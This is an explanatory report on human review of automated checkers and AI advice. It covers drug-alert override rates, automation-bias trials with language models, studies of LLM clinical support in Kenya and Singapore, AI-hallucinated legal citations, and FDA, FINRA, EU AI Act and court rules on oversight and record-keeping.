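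Pharmacists can reduce prescribing errors when they have time to act on alerts. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of alerts that appeared when pharmacists entered drug orders. The alerts were based on a comparison of each order with the patient's laboratory results. With the alerts, 33% of prescriptions for the targeted drugs had an unsuitable drug or dose, compared with 49% without them.

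### How often doctors override drug alerts

To override an alert is to continue with an order despite the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Both rates depended on the type of alert. These are the ranges across the individual studies, which differ slightly from the review's own summary for some types:

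| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Each study set its own criteria for an appropriate override, which probably explains some of the spread.

A high override rate can be consistent with careful review. If nine out of ten flags are false, a reviewer should dismiss nine out of ten. Reviewers can also override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. In 60% of the overrides, the recorded reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended".

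Reviewers risk dismissing true warnings along with false ones. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, then, doctors would accept 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. Even if all 10 accepted alerts called for a change, doctors would have dismissed about 14 of the 24 alerts that did, or nearly 60%.

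Results were worse for alerts about kidney function. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts, and the researchers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed more than half of the alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports better results for drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts, and 68% of the sampled overrides were appropriate, although the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The hospitals had already screened out many unimportant alerts, which may have helped.

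### Alert fatigue, and trials of fewer alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that didn't matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm.

Overriding alerts out of habit is hard to distinguish from good judgment. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely. But the alerts also appeared when doctors renewed prescriptions, and a doctor has good reason to dismiss a warning about a painkiller the patient already tolerates. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals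 in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts.

Some alerts reach people who can't act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It appeared if a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished the first part of the verification, so training doctors to pay more attention wouldn't have fixed it.

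The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a trial in Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, planned it as a stepped-wedge trial, in which units switch to the new system at different times and in random order. The new system warned only about interactions highly relevant in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that, among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

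Cutting the number of alerts can greatly increase the share that matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut alerts by 75%. If the redesign kept every significant alert, about one in three of the remaining alerts would be significant, up from about one in twelve.

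Someone has to choose which alerts to remove, and databases often disagree about how severe an interaction is, as they do for amiodarone with clopidogrel. The wider research on alerts is also weak. Only two of the 13 randomised trials in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against bias.

### When reviewers accept wrong advice

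The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a professional follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a professional fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

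Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured the radiologists' trust, not how often a real product would mislead them.

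A randomised trial in 2025 found the same bias with a language model. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had added. The graders didn't know which group each doctor was in, as the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies. About 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions, and the group with flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but it didn't prevent the problem.

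A later trial tested whether a warning would help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. About half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

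This suggests that a checker's flags can counteract automation bias, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Half of the cases also contained an error, which favoured the warnings. Errors are rarer in practice, so a larger share of the red lights would be false, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

### What "no problems found" can do

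A reviewer who trusts a clean result can miss the same errors the checker missed. In the earlier example with 50 wrong page numbers among 1,000 citations, GPT-4o flagged 30 of the errors and missed 20. If a reviewer examines only the flagged citations, all 20 stay in the document. A reviewer who reads every citation without a checker would do better if she found more than 30 of the errors. With Claude Opus 4.6, which flagged 18, she would need to find only 19. The checker adds protection only if she still reads the citations it didn't flag.

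More precise wording of the result could help reviewers. "No problems found" suggests that the document is correct. A more accurate message would be "38 of 45 citations found. Seven not checked. Page numbers and legal claims not tested." The experiments with wrong advice didn't compare such messages, so it isn't clear how much the wording would change what reviewers do.

The same reviewer can fail in both ways. After weeks of false flags, she may dismiss new ones without reading them but still assume that a page without flags is safe.

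### Kenya: harmful advice that followed the guidelines

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied how staff used GPT-4o at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't doctors. Staff could press a button to get the model's comments on their notes, then revise the notes or leave them unchanged.

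A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these encounters and judged that the model's advice fully or mostly agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 (99%). But they found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of those, the final notes reflected at least part of that advice.

Agreement with the guidelines didn't make the advice safe. Only 14 responses departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses agreed with them. The panel found hallucinations in 50 responses, so a checker that caught every hallucination and every departure from the guidelines would still have passed at least 51 harmful responses.

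One likely reason is that a guideline gives the right treatment for a diagnosis, but the diagnosis may be wrong or incomplete. The panel's most common concerns were inappropriate medication (54 responses) and the omission of an important possible diagnosis (37). For example, one response didn't suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with lower right abdominal pain.

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. These figures are not directly comparable, because clinicians usually had to change their notes to benefit from good advice, while harmful advice could appear in the final notes without any change. In 62% of encounters, clinicians changed nothing. When the researchers re-examined the cases rated as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician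 had already written down. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a reluctance to revise rather than a preference for bad advice.

The harm estimate is uncertain too. One evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, many of the ratings were judgment calls, and follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. The clinicians' own first drafts raised safety concerns in 37% of encounters, much more often than the model's advice did. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

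### Singapore: pharmacist, system and both together

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether a language model could help pharmacists find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties, with 91 errors based on ones that pharmacists at their hospital had reported. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with comments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

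| | Pharmacist alone | System alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Serious errors found | About 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Precision | 52% | 35% | 57% |

Pharmacists using the system did best on all three measures. They apparently rejected many of its false flags, since their precision was much higher than the system's alone. But the difference in errors found wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), and with only six pharmacists, one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the result.

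The pharmacists found 52% of the errors in doses and dosing schedules when working alone, but only 43% with the system. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing rules vary between hospitals and that the model had no curated or current dosing guidelines. The pharmacists may have relied on the system even though it was weak in this area, which would fit automation bias. The study didn't test this explanation, and the nine-point drop could also be chance in a group this small.

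Adding a human reviewer doesn't always improve accuracy. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI didn't outperform the AI alone. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer may overrule correct answers. A hospital would have to compare the AI alone, the reviewer alone, and the two together on its own work, as Ong and colleagues did, but with more reviewers.

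### Checking after the last edit

Quinn Patton, a law firm in Maryland, ran into trouble by using an AI tool to edit its briefs. Its lawyers say they researched the cases in Westlaw and wrote the briefs themselves before using the tool. It was a closed system, meaning that it didn't share data outside the firm, and it was supposed to use only the cases they had researched. Donald Quinn, one of the partners, said its errors included "turning standard citations into quotes", which left real cases followed by words that the courts never wrote.

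The firm filed at least five briefs that judges or opposing lawyers flagged for false quotations, according to The Daily Record's *AI hallucinations lead judges to scold Severna Park lawyers* (2026). A judge in Washington had already warned Quinn about hallucinations in October 2025. His partner filed a motion with inaccurate quotations less than a month later, and the firm kept filing faulty briefs until March. The firm's explanation may not account for all of the errors, since opposing counsel in one case wrote that a brief relied on citations "that do not exist".

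The firm needed to match the quotations in the final text against the sources. It could also have compared the drafts from before and after the edit in ordinary word-processing software, which shows every new quotation mark. Neither step requires AI. Checking every citation before the edit would have found nothing wrong, and checking afterward that the cases existed would have missed the false quotations, because the cases were real.

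A checker can ensure that the final check comes after all editing by tying its result to the exact text it examined. If even one word changes afterwards, the software marks the result as out of date and reruns the check. This matters even for small edits, because a tool that corrects grammar can also alter a number or remove "not".

James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who lectures on AI in courts, told The Daily Record that lawyers take on more work because they believe AI saves time, and then have no time to check its output.

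### Remedies, and how good the evidence is

**Showing the source passage.** Some legal tools, such as Clearbrief, display the source documents beside the text, according to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*. Some indirect evidence supports this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, so making verification easier should help. But it also reports that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The software should therefore copy the passage directly from the source instead of showing a model's description of it. In Verma's experiment, for example, GPT-5 often wrote that a page "expressly states" something that wasn't there. The reviewer also needs a link to the full document, because the software may pick a sentence from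 a dissent.

**Sampling unflagged items.** A reviewer can pick random items that the checker passed and examine them as carefully as the flagged ones. The Kenyan study shows what this can reveal, because its panel read whole encounters whether or not anything had been flagged. A small sample can easily mislead, though. GPT-4o left 638 of the 1,000 citations unflagged, and 20 of those were wrong. A random sample of 50 from the 638 would have about a one in five chance of including none of the 20. If a sample of *n* items contains no errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of unflagged items are wrong, a reviewer would have to examine about 300 and find no errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25 hours, so it makes more sense as a monthly audit than as a step in reviewing every document.

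**Planting known errors.** An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some in a few documents and counting how many they find, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. If she also finds 21 real errors, there were probably about 30, so about nine remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. It is also rough, because with only 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

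The trials with deliberately wrong advice show that planted errors can measure automation bias, but they didn't test whether regular planting makes reviewers more careful. The errors should go into copies of records or training cases, because a planted overdose in a live record could reach a patient if someone forgot to remove it.

**Recording reasons for overrides.** In Shanghai, doctors gave a reason for 25,844 flagged prescriptions, and 97% of those went through. Doctors who intended to keep a prescription had to give a reason, so the figure suggests that a written reason seldom stops an order by itself, not that asking for one is useless. Reasons are useful if someone follows them up. If many doctors write "patient has tolerated this before", the hospital can stop repeating that alert for patients who have taken the combination safely. If a doctor writes "will monitor", software can check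 a few days later whether anyone ordered the test.

Reviewers' reasons for overriding flags can also help to interpret the override rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking these reasons together with response times and patient outcomes, because an override may reflect a false alert, a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision. A law firm could do the same with citation flags. If reviewers dismiss 95% of "not found" results and later checks show that the reviewers were right, the firm should fix the lookup. If the reviewers were wrong, it should look at how much time each of them has.

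## What regulators and courts require of the reviewer

In most regulated work, a clean result from a checker doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility. The rules differ on who has to review an output, how much of the review software may do, and what record has to remain:

| Regime | Who reviews | Can software do it instead? | Required record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Every lawyer who signs the filing | It can help, but the signer stays responsible | No standard record, but a judge can ask how the lawyer checked |
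| US guidance on clinical software | The clinician who receives the recommendation | Software that replaces the clinician's judgment counts as a medical device | No log of reviews, but the software should show its sources, inputs and gaps |
| US rules for brokers | A qualified supervisor, before most mass communications go out | Not for that approval, though a 2026 proposal would require it less often | The communication, its dates of use, who approved it and when |
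| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People assigned by the organisation that uses the system | No | Automatic logs, for at least six months |

### US courts: the lawyer who signs

In federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have support. Because the duty comes with the signature, it applies to each person who signs, no matter who or what wrote the draft. In February 2026 a Kansas judge sanctioned several lawyers in one patent case for signing filings with fabricated authority, as Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports.

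The Fifth Circuit dealt with a similar failure on appeal the same month. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, explains why the court fined Heather Hersh $2,500 for a reply brief that she alone had signed. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The cited decisions were real, so looking up their numbers would have revealed none of these errors. Each kind required a different check:

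| What the brief claimed | What the court found | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooter & Gell* says sanctions "must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices" | The quotation was fabricated | A text search of the decision |
| *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed a sanctions award | It affirmed the award | Reading the decision |
| The other side never served a formal Rule 11 motion | It had served one | The case file |

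The court ordered Hersh to explain "whether and how" she had verified the brief. She answered that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the court asked which ones, she named several legal databases and two generative AI products. The judges checked the case summaries in three of the databases and found none of the faulty quotations or claims. Hersh never described any steps she had taken to verify the brief, so the court concluded that she had taken none. It added that it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

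No rule required Hersh to keep a log of her checks, but a dated record of a quotation search would have given her something to show the court. A general policy is no substitute for such a record. Hersh had sworn to another court in June 2025, about three months before she filed the brief, that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour.

Elrod accepts that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully, but doesn't address whether an automated check could count as verification. A lookup is probably a reasonable way to confirm that a case exists. Relying on software alone to confirm what a case decided would be risky, because even the better models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark missed many misrepresented decisions.

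### US medicine: whether the clinician can see the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches the question through the design of the software. Some software counts as a medical device, which brings it under FDA oversight, but in 2016 Congress exempted certain tools that support clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

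1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

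Software that fails any of these conditions remains a device. Developers can still sell it, but they may need FDA clearance or approval first.

A drug interaction checker can qualify. The FDA gives drug interaction warnings as an example, if they draw on current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. It recommends that the software display the source prominently and link directly to it.

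In the earlier example of apixaban for an 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg, a warning that the dose is too high would need to show her age and weight beside the label's criteria for a lower dose so that the clinician could review it. The FDA also recommends that software point out missing inputs, which would matter if her record had no recent weight.

The fourth condition is harder to meet when a checker relies on a language model's judgment. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software was developed and validated, and wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to the particular patient. A model can write a fluent explanation, but Sadhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the explanation may have little connection to the verdict. Quoting the label and the patient's data would be a sounder basis for review.

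The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from a few routine measurements, but the same software stays under FDA oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

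But the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. A drug-interaction checker in intensive care might handle a routine medication change and an emergency on the same day.

The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so a chatbot that tells a woman when to stop taking isotretinoin can't qualify by showing her its sources. Under other policies, however, the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk patient software.

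The FDA's test covers whether clinicians are able to review a recommendation, but not whether they actually do. In the 2025 trial, doctors given flawed suggestions from GPT-4o reasoned less accurately even though they had the details of each case. The FDA writes that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the fourth condition. Such a test would be more informative if it included some wrong recommendations and measured how many of them the clinicians rejected.

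### US finance: approval before use

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. Its *2210. Communications with the Public* usually requires a registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the right qualification, to approve a written message before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. An AI-written fund recommendation for 26 customers would need that approval, but the firm could review one for 25 customers under its general supervisory procedures.

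The main exceptions are posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm still has to supervise both.

For each retail communication, the firm must keep a copy, the dates of first and last use, the name of any principal who approved it and the date of approval. It must also record the source of any statistical table or chart. If no principal approved the communication in advance, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. None of these records shows what the principal checked, how long the review took or whether a checker had raised a flag.

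FINRA also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission would make the message misleading. A principal who relied on a checker that tests only the statements in the text would miss this part of the duty.

Firms can use AI in their supervision. FINRA's *GenAI*, a page of guidance for 2026, suggests that a firm's policies cover the model's accuracy and reliability. It also suggests storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. These are suggestions, but the firm's duty to have a reasonably designed supervisory system is binding.

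FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposes to drop the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which communications still need prior approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message recommends the product, and the author's experience. For the rest, the firm would have to train staff, monitor messages and follow up on problems. FINRA writes that AI tools can be part of this supervision if firms vet, test and monitor them. The firm would remain fully responsible for every message.

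The comment period ended on 11 September. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved a separate change to Rule 2210 on 15 October that lets firms show certain investors projected returns, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

Supporters of the proposal see gaps in it. *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* asks for more guidance on how firms should document risk-based review. *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* argues that firms first need to capture every message, because they can't review messages they never recorded. *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reports that a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI more closely.

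### The EU: people who can overrule the system

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or help judges research and interpret the law. Many checkers fall outside these categories. A lawyer's citation checker isn't covered because the legal category is for systems that help judges, and Voboril's prototype wouldn't be covered because it is for loans to companies rather than people.

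Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires the system to help overseers stay aware of it, although flawed suggestions misled even doctors with AI training in the 2025 trial. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

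Software therefore can't replace human oversight, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve every output. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and organisations must retain the logs they control for at least six months. For remote identification, the log must show which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the match. A citation checker could usefully record the same details.

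Many of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed stricter rules for factories that make medicines. Its draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing guidelines would bar LLMs from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

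The draft would require manufacturers to define the intended use of the simpler models it would allow in critical uses, and to test each model on data it hadn't seen. The model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaced, so the manufacturer would first need to know how well that process worked. A manufacturer that tested a model less thoroughly because a person reviewed the results would have to keep records of that review. The final text may differ.

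### A record that someone else can check

None of these regimes sets out a complete record for a checker of AI text. A useful one would let an outsider work out what the checker tested, what it found and what people did about it. For a legal brief, it could look like this:

| What to keep | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | A digital fingerprint of the final file | Whether anyone edited the brief after the check |
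| The database and time | CourtListener, 3 November, 10:40 | What the checker could have found at that moment |
| The versions of the model, prompt and rules | The model's full version name and the instructions it received | Which test results apply |
| The scope | 38 of 45 citations found, page numbers not tested | What the lack of a flag means |
| Flags and responses | "Quotation on page 6 not in source"; the lawyer corrected it at 11:15 | Whether someone acted, and why |
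| Test results | Recall and false positive rate on similar briefs | How much a clean result is worth |

Versions matter because the same check can give a different result later. If paroxetine taken with tramadol had harmed a patient in 2019, before the French database raised the combination's rating, an investigator would need the 2019 entry to tell whether the checker had failed or had correctly applied a rating that was too low.

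The organisation should also keep the original result, because a language model may give a different one if someone runs the check again. Amazon's checker is supposed to provide auditable proof, so its record also has to include the translation of the chatbot's answer into logic. Without that translation, an auditor can confirm that the proof is valid but not that it applies to what the chatbot wrote.

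Test results are useful only if the test matches the intended use. Verma's models did better on briefs than on court opinions, but a law firm that checks contracts could not rely on either set of figures. It would need to test the checker on contracts and repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or database changed significantly.

A log of overrides should include the reviewer's name, the reason and the time. If someone dismissed 40 flags in 30 seconds, the times would show that the review was superficial. But a slower pace wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read the sources. The log could also count against a reviewer by showing that she ignored a correct warning. This gives reviewers a reason to take warnings seriously, but also a reason to avoid using a checker at all.

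### Does a signature make the output safer?

The Fifth Circuit once considered requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify with every filing either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments called this unnecessary because existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed, dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website.

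In *Fletcher*, Elrod maintains that the existing rules are sufficient, but also writes that the problem is getting worse. The declaration about AI might not have changed much, because Hersh had already signed the brief and could have signed a second statement just as easily. But a specific question about AI might prompt some lawyers to check a draft before filing it. The court cites no data on whether such declarations reduce errors.

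The case for mandatory sign-off is that it gives someone the authority to stop an output and a personal reason to examine it. That person may also notice problems that no checker tests for, such as a needless concession. The randomised trial of alerts for pharmacists shows that human review can work. But those pharmacists had useful information and could act on it, and requiring a signature doesn't guarantee either condition.

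Critics reply that sign-off often puts the blame on reviewers without giving them real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look safer than they are. He would require agencies to present evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

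Qualified reviewers can miss many violations. A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it with FINRA, yet FINRA staff found that about 17,000 (10%) of the 172,898 retail communications filed after first use between 2023 and 2025 broke the rules. They also found violations in 24% of the 4,501 filed before first use.

New firms account for most of the second figure. Staff found problems in 889 of the new firms' 1,295 first-year filings, or 69%, compared with about 6% of the other filings made before first use. A principal's approval may therefore be much less reliable at a firm that is still learning the rules. Nobody counted the errors that principals corrected before filing, so these figures don't show that approval is useless. The figures also aren't limited to text written by AI.

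Much of the dispute depends on volume. *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* argues that when a model drafts ten thousand communications, "reviewing any one of them is theater", and that a firm should instead have to demonstrate control over the system that produces them. At five minutes each, reading all ten thousand would take more than 800 hours. The argument is much weaker for a legal brief. Checking 45 citations at the same rate would take less than four hours, so the lawyer who signs the brief can reasonably be expected to do it.

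If a random sample of 300 messages out of ten thousand contains no errors, this suggests that fewer than about 1% of all the messages are wrong. Nearly 100 customers could still have received a faulty message, which may be tolerable for a reminder about office hours but not for advice to move a pension into a complex fund. FINRA's proposal would let firms require prior approval for messages like the pension advice and monitor messages like the reminder by sampling.
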